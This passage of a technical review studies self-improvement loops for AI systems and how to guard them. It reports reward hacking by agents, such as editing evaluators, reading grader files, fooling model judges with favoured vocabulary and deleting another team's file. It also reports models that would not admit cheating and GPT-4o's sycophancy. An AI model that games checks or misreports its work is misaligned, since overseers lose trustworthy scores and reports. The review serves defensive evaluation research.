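In this experiment, F rose from 65% to 91%. The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, since only wrong answers can inflate the score, so it must be small for a system that is nearly always right. This limit affects how to read the headline result, because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was under 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, and a loop trying to fix a system's last few failures works mainly on such cases.

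Adding more judges helped only a little. Models from the Llama and Gemma families, which were not used in training, also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel of three judges that had to agree unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 44% before. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, so their errors coincide. An audit that uses a similar judge can miss the same errors.

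The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown. It accepted 1.2% of them, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the problem. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Here it could solve about 93% of the problems that the hobbled model got wrong, which is unusually favourable. The method also needs a single answer to compare, which a task such as writing a report doesn't have.

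Loops that never train a model face the same risk. Zhou found the pattern again, in both code and competition mathematics, when only choosing the answer a judge scored highest from several. In one of Wahi's suites, the optimiser had the system explain its answers in vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding defects. Chen and colleagues describe a milder case in MASS, a loop in which one model acts, evaluates and optimises. Its scores from model judges rose, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

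Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough. Wahi refined a rubric for rating code over four rounds, and agreement with the reference ratings did not improve. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, then raised exact agreement from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories. This change is easy enough to be worth making, but the evidence for it is weak because the gain was only five repositories, the original rubric had already matched 25, and a model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

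### How often gains are empty

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, is the study closest to an ordinary improvement loop. Its agents repeatedly rewrote a program, ran it and used its score to guide the next version. Some optimised GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips, using the KernelBench benchmark. Others worked on ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems from programming contests. The experiments used three frontier models and five agent configurations, with thousands of runs. The agents could see only a public set of evaluations, but the researchers also scored the programs on held-back tasks that represented the real objective.

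In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the public score rose but the real one did not. The share of optimisations that gained only on the public tasks grew with the length of the run, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The paper calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its measure is broader than the term usually implies. It would also count a program that got a lucky timing or suited the particular public inputs, not just one that exploited a faulty test. The rates are therefore best read as the frequency of false gains from any cause. They also don't give the share of visible gains that were false, because some of the other optimisations may have shown no visible gain. For the same reason, part of the rise between 10 and 100 steps may come from runs that had found no gain by step 10, and so had none that could be false.

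Luck alone probably doesn't explain that rise. In a null run without ties, the chance that at least one proposal beats the starting score is 91% after ten proposals and 99% after a hundred, so luck would have produced most of its empty gains by step 10. A search that gradually finds and exploits weaknesses in the public tasks fits the figures better, although a null run is only a rough model of these agents.

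The researchers also tried *retrospection*, in which the agent stops to criticise its own work, either at random or after a large jump in the public score. In some cases this reduced empty gains on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 points. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce them, and in some settings it made them worse. Self-criticism is easy to add, but a team should test it on its own loop before relying on it.

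Rates are much lower when researchers count only exploits visible in the logs. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis and similar work. Each task had an honest solution and some natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or reading a file meant for the grader. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had little reinforcement learning. The two models differ in all their training after the base model, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that reinforcement learning encourages exploits.

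Closing shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's files from the environment, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not decline. Prohibitions in the prompt worked less well in Kouremetis, where about a quarter of the cheating remained, though the tasks and models were different.

Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had more on harder versions. This is a problem for improvement loops because a successful loop will eventually have only the hard tasks left to solve.

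### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest of those reported, at 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

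This ranking compares developers at one moment, so it is weaker evidence that models in general are improving. There are some signs that individual companies' models are. Gray Swan lists a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, which is newer than Google's 3.8 Flash but may also belong to a more capable tier. OpenAI's models seem to have improved more. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its capability measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR as finding that the model exploited loopholes more than any public model it had evaluated. Five months later, a successor had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test.

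But the two tests are too different to measure the change. Gray Swan's scenarios include overstepping a boundary, such as deleting another team's file to free up space, as well as fooling a scorer. Models also seem to cheat more on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on such tasks in 2026, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

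The studies so far measure different things, and their rates should not be averaged:

| Study | What it counted | Rate | Effect of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Optimisations that gained on public tasks only | 73.8% and 46.8% | Self-critique: mixed |
| Jain | Successful runs that retrieved the known fix | 63% | Sealed environment: score fell 14 points |
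| Atinafu and Cohen | Episodes with an edit to the evaluator | About 50% | Locked evaluator: none succeeded |
| Kouremetis | Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | 33.0% | Strict instructions: 8.5% |
| Thaman | Runs with a logged exploit | 0 to 13.9% | Hardening: 87.7% lower |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8 to 62.8% | Not reported |

### Why a low rate is still a problem for a loop

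These rates describe single runs, but a loop makes many attempts and keeps the highest scorer. Suppose each proposal independently has a 0.8% chance of exploiting the suite, the lowest nonzero rate in the table. In 100 proposals, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. At 8% per proposal, it is practically certain. A low rate is therefore not reassuring over hundreds of rounds, although it is untested whether cheating on tasks predicts cheating when writing changes.

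One accepted exploit can also stop further progress. If it adds 15 points, a later candidate without it would need at least eight real improvements of 2 points each, all in one step, to win. The loop will therefore tend to keep only changes that preserve the exploit. A lucky incumbent causes a similar lock-in, but a larger suite or a rescoring won't remove the lock-in caused by an exploit.

Exploits can also spread through the loop's own history. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated even though the shared record of earlier submissions was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. After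 seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty.

Many loops show the proposer a log of earlier attempts, including the failures, so that it won't repeat them. Vaid's results suggest that leaving an exploit in that log encourages the proposer to use it. When a team finds an exploit, it should repair the test, return to the last version without the exploit, and delete the attempt from everything the proposer reads, keeping a copy elsewhere for its own records.

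### Checks to make before a run

Most of the defects above could have been found before any loop started. The following checks take a few hours to a few days, depending on the test suite.

1. Submit work that should fail. Useful examples are an empty answer, the same answer to every question, output in the wrong format, and a version of the system with its main function deleted. Add some plausible wrong solutions too, since crude ones are easy to reject. Each should score no better than guessing. Output that the test software can't read should count as a failure and raise an alert, never receive a default score.
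2. Submit work that should pass, including correct solutions in an unusual form. Wahi had a test that demanded a 50% overlap in words with a reference passage, and it failed correct quotations that left out standard wording. A person should also check a sample of the expected answers against their original source, which would probably have exposed the reversed compliance labels.
3. Look for answers from inside the test environment, with the same permissions that the system has. The search should cover results from earlier runs, repository history, grader files and the internet. Then run the incumbent with all of these sealed off. If the score drops sharply, read the transcripts of the items that changed, because the restriction may also have removed something the system legitimately needs.
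4. Compute the score on a machine or account that the system can't write to, from a clean copy of the grader, and keep the test data away from the training code. Try a simple scripted attack on each route to confirm that both protections work.
5. Plant at least one *canary*, a test that no honest system can pass, and leave it out of the score. A pass means that answers are leaking, even if nobody knows how. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, uses a related method, placing detectable shortcuts in ordinary terminal tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. A few such tasks would give a rough exploit rate for the proposer and the system before the run. Neither method detects weak tests or a gullible judge.
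6. Measure any model judge on answers whose correctness is known, especially well-written wrong ones. If the system is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, then wrong answers already contribute 12 points to the pass rate. Optimisation could raise that to as much as 40 points without a single additional right answer.
7. Add mechanical checks that can veto a change regardless of its score. Wahi's rejected edits that told the system to read files or run commands, added too many examples, or broke the output format. In about 50 rounds across ten suites, the checks and the automatic reversals stopped 13 changes. Six of those had lowered the pass rate, three were instructions to use files or commands, and one was the placeholder rubric.
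8. Run the whole task from start to finish, even if the loop will select on separate steps. If the success rate is zero, find out which step blocks it before spending weeks improving the others.

A team with only a day should start with the wrong answers and the sealed run, because they need little new software and can reveal faults that would make every later score meaningless. No list covers exploits nobody has thought of, so someone still needs to monitor the loop's logs while it runs.

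## Measuring abilities the suite leaves out

A system can get worse even when every test in the suite is sound. Suppose a loop is improving a customer-service agent, and a candidate produces these results on 100 tests:

| Type of request | Tests | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 50 | 33 | 43 | 11 | 1 |
| Product questions | 30 | 20 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
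| Refunds | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Locking a stolen account | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 78 | 16 | 8 |

The pass rate rises by 8 points, so greedy acceptance keeps the candidate. But the agent, which used to lock every stolen account, now fails to do so in three cases out of eight. This regression is hard to see in the average because stolen-account cases count the same as late-parcel cases.

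In this case at least, the results for each item would reveal the problem, but they would not show that an untested ability had declined or that a real gain was limited to tasks like those in the suite.

### Items lost while the average rises

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted lost items in a language model, Qwen3-8B, that trained on its own solutions to mathematics problems in three rounds of 256 problems each. One method, STaR, kept the solutions with the correct final answer. Another kept those whose final answer matched the model's most common one.

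To see what changed, the researchers had the model answer each of 1,163 other problems 128 times at every stage. They counted a problem as solved if at least 59% of the answers were right and unsolved if fewer than 41% were. Problems between those thresholds kept their previous label, so that small fluctuations would not count as changes.

STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model ended up not solving 106 problems that it could solve at the start. When it was trained on the majority answer, the same happened with 88 problems. The share of right answers fell by more than 23 points on 58 of the 106 problems and 60 of the 88. In 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, that share never changed by more than 23 points on any problem.

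Some problems will change label even if the model doesn't change. Xu and colleagues measured how many by treating repeated evaluations of the untrained model as if they were successive rounds. This null comparison typically showed 10 problems learned and 8 lost, so nearly all of the losses above were real. Their first version used only two evaluations and found 5 lost. The trained models had four evaluations each, which gave borderline problems more chances to change label, so a fair comparison needed four as well.

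The researchers chose problems near the boundary between solved and unsolved, so these counts don't give a natural rate of forgetting. Losses this large are not inevitable. A reinforcement-learning method tested on the same problems lost only 9, about as many as the null, while learning 19.

Running each test once doesn't reliably show which problems a model has lost the ability to solve. On 200 problems, with one answer per problem, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 and lose 9, mainly because the server processes many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. With 64 requests at a time, 8% of the verdicts changed between two passes, compared with 2% when the requests went one by one.

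Generating 128 answers per test is impractical for most loops, but they can rerun just the items that seem lost. In the customer-service example, running the 8 such items 20 times with each version would take 320 runs. The incumbent needs rerunning too, since it may have passed some of them by luck.

The limits of a test can also cause an apparent loss. In a third variant, Qwen3-8B trained on a larger model's solutions and picked up that model's wordy style. The share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective method look like the most destructive. Anyone investigating lost items should therefore first check for cut-off answers and timeouts.

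Claims of new abilities also need a baseline that compares the untrained model with itself. A common measure counts problems that a model never solved in its first set of attempts but solved at least once after training. In one such baseline comparison, this measure counted 7 of 25 competition problems as gained, even though there had been no training. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, but over 110 such comparisons, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the eligible problems as gained.

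### A collapse the tests can detect

Some declines are easy to see. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. Its pass@1, the share of problems it solves on the first attempt, rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. That was a single run. In a larger set of shorter runs, the model also peaked and then declined, but the average drop was about 17 points.

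A loop that measures pass@1 and stores earlier versions can recover from such a collapse. When Lin restarted training from the version saved at step 50, the model scored 81% after 20 more steps, but training restarted from step 150 ended at zero.

The danger is greater if the loop monitors a different signal from the one that collapses. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the reward came from the model's majority vote on the training problems. Between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed its collapse, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%. Over the same period, the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had started repeating itself endlessly.

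Lin also warns of hidden losses in secondary abilities, but the evidence for those is much weaker. The paper gives the example of a change that raises pass@1 by 6% but makes solutions less varied and hard problems less likely to be solved. This is only an illustration, because the experiments did not track variety or hard cases during training.

Lin did measure how the finished models performed on other tasks. Models given three short rounds of ordinary training scored 45.6% on Python problems like those used in training and 17.8% on C++ problems. Models trained with Lin's control method scored 32.1% and 24.3%. A loop judged only by Python scores would select the first group, although the second may be better at C++. Each group had only three seeds, so the C++ difference could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks C++ results for the untrained 7B model, so it shows that Python gains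 did not carry over to C++, but not that training made C++ performance worse.

### Gains that stay close to the suite

Gains from three loops transferred unevenly to outside benchmarks. In *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each round tested the model on 3,000 feedback questions to find its weaknesses, then trained three candidates on different sets of new examples and kept the one that scored highest on a separate selection set.

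| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on feedback questions | 39.6% | 32.8% | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| Average of seven external benchmarks | 30.15 | 43.22 | 46.23 | 46.61 |
| External gain in the round | – | 13.07 | 3.01 | 0.38 |

The feedback errors kept falling at nearly the same pace while the external gains almost disappeared. Four benchmarks declined in the last round, three that the paper names and a fourth in its results that fell by 0.15 points. The largest decline was 1.4 points, on a benchmark of 1,317 questions. If the two versions' results differed on 10% of those questions, the standard error would be 0.9 points, so even that decline could be due to chance.

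The flattening is less certain than it looks in the table. Another set of results, averaged over three training seeds, starts from the same 30.15 but then shows gains of 3.3, 1.9 and 2.6 points, with no sign of levelling off. The paper does not explain the difference. It also lists overall development scores of 30.15 and 43.22 for the first round, identical to the external averages, so the two sets of tests may not have been fully separate.

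Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case in *RRSI*. Their loop edited an agent's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model, and scored each version on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested the final versions on 40 unused tasks from the same legal benchmark and on three unfamiliar benchmarks of professional work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used by the loop | Unused legal tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
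|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Ordinary loop | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The ordinary loop gained the most on its development tasks but almost nothing on unfamiliar ones, and its agent used more than twice as much text per attempt. RRSI limits how many edits a proposal can combine, rejects edits that mention particular test cases, and requires extra computation to bring a matching gain. It improved less than the ordinary loop on the development tasks but far more on the unfamiliar ones.

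Scores on the unused legal tasks didn't reveal this difference. Four earlier methods also gained 1.6 to 2.3 points on those tasks, but two of them scored 0.5 and 1.7 points below the original harness on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Testing on new items of the same kind can detect overfitting to the old items, but it can't show whether a system has adapted to the benchmark's general style.

Changes that fix recurring weaknesses may transfer better. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrites its own software after comparing several attempts, either its own failures on different tasks or different versions' attempts at the same task. Earlier systems, including HGM, the paper's main baseline, worked from one failed attempt at a time. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing attempts helps distinguish a defect in the agent from a failure specific to one task.

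The agent's score on the programming benchmark Polyglot rose from 50.8% to about 93%. Chen and colleagues report that the same software gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, neither of which the loop had used. HGM's software lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. The new method's gains therefore transferred substantially but not fully. The gains are hard to compare, since a point may be harder to win on one benchmark than on another.

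Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 24 reported gains that transferred only partly, failed to transfer or later reversed. This proportion can't be treated as a failure rate, because most of the studies did not publish their results in a form that would reveal such a problem. In six of the 24, the failure affected a comparison method or a rejected candidate, not the system the study proposed.

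### A deployed case: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it did so because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

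The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

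People made this decision, but they relied on the same kind of evidence an automated loop would use. They also overruled testers who were uneasy about the update. A loop would have been even less likely to stop it, because it would have had no such testers. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural concerns even when A/B results are good.

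### Choosing what to protect

A *protected ability* is one that a change must not damage by more than a set amount, however much it improves the target score. By Lin's definition, a change causes a hidden regression if the target score rises while a protected ability falls by more than a tolerance, ε.

The list has to be short, for reasons that the false-alarm rates below make clear. The following are good candidates:

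- **Rare tasks with costly failures.** In the opening example, locking stolen accounts deserves its own test set because eight items in a general suite have too little influence on the average.
- **Whatever would be easiest to sacrifice for a higher score.** If users rate the answers, this is probably honesty or willingness to disagree. For an agent that can make extra attempts, it is cost. Asking how a lazy optimiser would win points is a good way to find these.
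- **The main ability in a different setting.** The results in *RRSI* suggest using a second benchmark with another format and source, as well as new items from the first.

Models must also score high enough on a check at the start for a decline to show. Lin tested models on programming problems written in languages other than English, but every version scored about 0%, so the check could not have revealed a decline.

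Test items that the incumbent passes every time give few false alarms, but they may not start failing until the damage is serious. Items that it passes about half the time reveal damage sooner, but their results are noisier. A sensible mix is mostly the first kind, with some of the second.

No list will cover everything, and Lin says that losses in untracked abilities go undetected. A person should therefore occasionally read some ordinary outputs without a checklist, as OpenAI's expert testers in effect did.

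### Setting a tolerated loss

The tolerance should depend on how much harm a failure does. Suppose 1% of requests concern stolen accounts, and failing one is 50 times as bad as failing an ordinary request. A change that improves the other 99% by 2 points produces 0.99 × 2, or about 2 units of benefit. Each point lost on stolen accounts does 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 units of harm. A 4-point loss would cancel the whole benefit, so the tolerance should be well below 4 points. The weight of 50 is a judgement, but writing it down is better than using the plain average, which gives every request a weight of 1.

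The check then has to be large enough to measure such a loss. If a share q of its items are discordant and the loop rejects any candidate whose measured loss exceeds ε, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% for a harmless change requires about

n = q · (1.64/ε)²

items. With 10% discordant, that is about 170 items for a tolerance of 4 points and 670 for 2 points. The eight account tests in the opening example are nowhere near enough, since each is worth 12.5 points.

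### What each check costs in false alarms

Every added check makes a good candidate more likely to fail by chance. The table shows how often a loop would reject a candidate that damages nothing, assuming that 10% of items are discordant and the checks are independent.

| Items per check | Tolerated loss | 1 check | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 5 points | 6% | 25% | 44% |
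| 300 | 2 points | 14% | 52% | 77% |
| 300 | 5 points | 0.3% | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 2% | 11% | 21% |

Ten small checks with a strict tolerance would raise so many false alarms that nearly all progress would stop. Three or four larger checks usually make better use of the same number of test runs. Raising the tolerance also reduces false alarms, but it lets more real losses through. A true loss exactly equal to the tolerance goes undetected about half the time, whatever the size of the check.

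One way to reduce false alarms is to repeat a failed check on fresh items and reject the candidate only if it fails again. With five checks of 100 items and a tolerance of 5 points, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 25% to under 2%. However, it would catch a true loss of exactly 5 points only a quarter of the time, so the method suits abilities where a moderate loss is acceptable.

*Phantom Gains* shows why repetition matters. A test of 10 harmful requests suggested that self-training had made the model 10 points less likely to refuse. With 50 requests, three repeats showed declines of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point decline was statistically significant by itself, but neither of the other repeats supported it. Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was probably smaller than about 11 points, which is too imprecise to show whether the model had become less safe.

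Some teams will want a few items that the system must never fail, and these need repeated runs too. If each of 20 such items has a 2% chance of failing by accident, running each one once will wrongly reject a harmless candidate 33% of the time. Running each item three times and counting only those that fail at least twice cuts that to about 2%. If an action is unacceptable even once, such as deleting a customer's data, the right response to an occasional failure is to fix the incumbent as well.

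Only candidates that have already won on the selection suite need the extra test runs, which keeps the number of runs down. In Karpathy's autoresearch run, that would have meant checking around 20 changes instead of 700. There is still little direct evidence that such vetoes lead to better systems. Lin's control method could in principle track many abilities, but in the main experiments it used only pass@1. The loop in *ECG-RSI* had a limit on declines, and in its first round all three candidates passed, with losses of 1.2 to 2.1 points in their worst groups.

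Small losses can also add up. If each accepted change lowers a protected ability by 1 point and the tolerance is 2 points, twenty changes could remove 20 points without one rejection. The loop in *RRSI* limits this drift in its main score by comparing each candidate with the best score so far, less an allowance for noise. For protected abilities, the version from before the run is a better reference, because its score has not benefited from selection. The tolerance then applies to the total loss since the start of the run.

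## Choosing the rule that accepts a change

Most loops use greedy acceptance. Stricter rules require more evidence before a change replaces the current version. This keeps out useless changes but also rejects real improvements that a small test suite can't confirm. Several groups proposed such rules in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether the extra strictness helps.

### One candidate under seven rules

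Suppose a test suite has 200 items. A candidate passes 14 that the incumbent failed and fails 6 that the incumbent passed. Its measured gain is 8 items, or 4 percentage points, so greedy acceptance keeps it.

*Select-then-confirm* splits the suite in two, picks the best candidate on one half, and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Whether this candidate is accepted depends on how the 20 discordant items are divided between the halves. It leads in both halves in about 88% of random splits.

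A *prior-based threshold* uses what a pilot run revealed about typical proposals. If true effects are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the measured gain has a standard error of e, the expected true gain is positive only when the measured gain exceeds

threshold = −μ·e²/σ²

In the earlier pilot example, μ was −2 points and σ was 2. With 20 discordant items out of 200, e² is about 5 squared points, so the threshold is 2.5 points. The candidate's measured gain of 4 points is above that, so the rule keeps it, although its estimated true gain is only 0.7 points. The threshold would be 5 points with 100 items and 0.5 points with 1,000. If proposals neither helped nor hurt on average, the threshold would be zero, the same as greedy acceptance.

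The *sign test* is a fixed paired test that gives the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate. Twenty tosses give 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time (p = 0.058), so a test at the 5% level narrowly rejects a candidate that wins 14 of 20 comparisons.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, turned the sign test into a series of bets. The loop starts with a wealth of 1 and works through the items, staking half its wealth on the candidate at each discordant one. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, none of the bets is favourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Here the final wealth is

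1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ = 4.6

which is too low. The order of the items matters, though. Eight wins at the start would bring the wealth to 25.6, and the loop would accept the candidate before it met a single loss. About 12% of the possible orders of 14 wins and 6 losses reach 20 at some point.

The two strictest rules limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. An *evenly split error budget*, or Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed chance equally among all the planned comparisons. For 100 rounds of four candidates, a 5% budget leaves 0.0125% for each comparison, so this candidate would need 19 wins out of 20.

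Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, argue that even this is not enough when a loop reuses its suite, because the later candidates depend on the earlier results. Their rule, REUSE, lets the proposer learn only which candidates the loop accepted. Each possible sequence of decisions then leads to a definite set of candidates, as in the counting argument for one-bit feedback, and REUSE shares the budget among all the sequences. At round t, after p acceptances, with K candidates a round and an overall level α, each comparison receives

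budget = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. At round 10, with two earlier acceptances, four candidates and a 5% overall level, that is

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 64) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸

Half of this goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the system's total improvement. A candidate with no losses would need 27 wins to pass, and one with 6 losses would need 46.

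| Rule | Wins needed out of 20 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 11 | None |
| Select-then-confirm | 11, with a lead in both halves | No fixed error rate |
| Prior-based threshold | 13 | Highest expected gain from one decision, if the pilot's figures apply |
| Sign test at 5% | 15 | At most a 5% chance of accepting a given useless candidate |
| PACE | 16, or fewer after a strong start | The same, although the test can stop early |
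| Evenly split budget, 400 comparisons | 19 | At most a 5% chance of any false acceptance in the run, if no candidate depends on the suite |
| REUSE, round 1 | 17 | At most a 5% chance of any false acceptance in the run, even if candidates depend on earlier decisions |
| REUSE, round 10 after two acceptances | More than 20 | The same |

### What the guarantees leave out

The sign test and PACE limit the chance of a false acceptance to 5% only for a single candidate chosen before anyone looks at the suite. If a loop tests the best of four useless candidates, that chance can approach 19%. Even on fresh items, a loop that tests one useless candidate per round will accept up to five of them in 100 rounds, on average. ZayxShawn states that PACE controls the error rate of each decision, not of the whole run.

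The share of accepted changes that are false depends on how many proposals help, and it can be well above 5% even when the test uses a 5% level. In the earlier worked example, with 100 items and 10 helpful proposals out of 100, a 5% test would accept about 1.6 of the 10 helpful changes and 1.0 of the 90 harmful ones, so about 40% of its acceptances would be false.

Gao and colleagues designed a rule, TRUST, that limits the share of bad changes among those accepted. In their experiments, they set it so that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes would lose 10 points or more. The rule gives promising candidates an easier test and relaxes as more changes are accepted. The proof that the limit holds assumes that reusing validation items raises a bad candidate's score by no more than a fixed amount, which the team has to guess. A system that stores the answers to those items would break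 that assumption.

REUSE replaces the guess with two conditions that a team can enforce. The first is that the suite must be independent of everything that shaped the starting system and the proposer, which rules out a public benchmark that the proposer memorised in training. The second is that only the decisions may get back to the proposer, which rules out a results folder that the proposer can read.

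The drawback of REUSE is that its threshold for accepting a change rises with every acceptance. Sun and colleagues prove that some such rise is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules. If the threshold rises much more slowly, a proposer that sees only the decisions can still force a false acceptance by combining many small chance gains into one submission. This proposer is deliberately hostile, and an ordinary one may never come close to doing this.

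All these guarantees apply only to the average score on tasks like those in the suite. A change that fools the grader raises that score, so even REUSE would be right, by its own definition, to accept it. The guarantees also don't cover abilities that the suite doesn't test.

### How often greedy acceptance is wrong

ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance in loops that edited the prompts of small Qwen models, using 40 test questions to select changes and 120 others to check each accepted one. In the first experiment, the starting prompt for school mathematics contained one harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. Over five runs with each of two models, greedy acceptance kept an average of 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them were false. PACE kept only the one real improvement in every run. An ordinary paired test did the same, so the betting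 scheme added little here except that it used about 18% fewer test runs than greedy acceptance.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. In a version with a milder handicap, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

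The second experiment had no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes in each run, and 72 to 100% of them were false, meaning they gained nothing. PACE averaged at most one acceptance in three runs. A high false-acceptance rate did not always make the system worse. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest lost nothing even though every accepted change was false.

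These rates are rough because each setting had only three to five runs, and because a check on 120 questions would often miss a real gain of a point or two and label the change false. When the incumbent keeps its first score, 100 worthless proposals produce about four acceptances. Thirteen or more acceptances suggest that this loop rescored the incumbent each round, so later proposals no longer had to beat a lucky high score.

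Sun and colleagues ran a much larger test on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from features of the land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a standard machine-learning program. They ran this process 30 times with a suite of 2,000 items and 30 times with one of 10,000, and checked every accepted change on 50,000 other items.

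| Rule | Accepted per run, 2,000 items | False | True gain, 2,000 items | True gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Paired test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Evenly split budget | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

The worst of the common rules, a search that builds on several of the top scorers, had a false-acceptance rate of 20.7%. REUSE had no false acceptances, and its final gain matched that of greedy acceptance. Thirty runs without an error can't confirm a 5% limit precisely, since a rule that failed in 9% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of producing thirty error-free runs. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the limit than the runs are.

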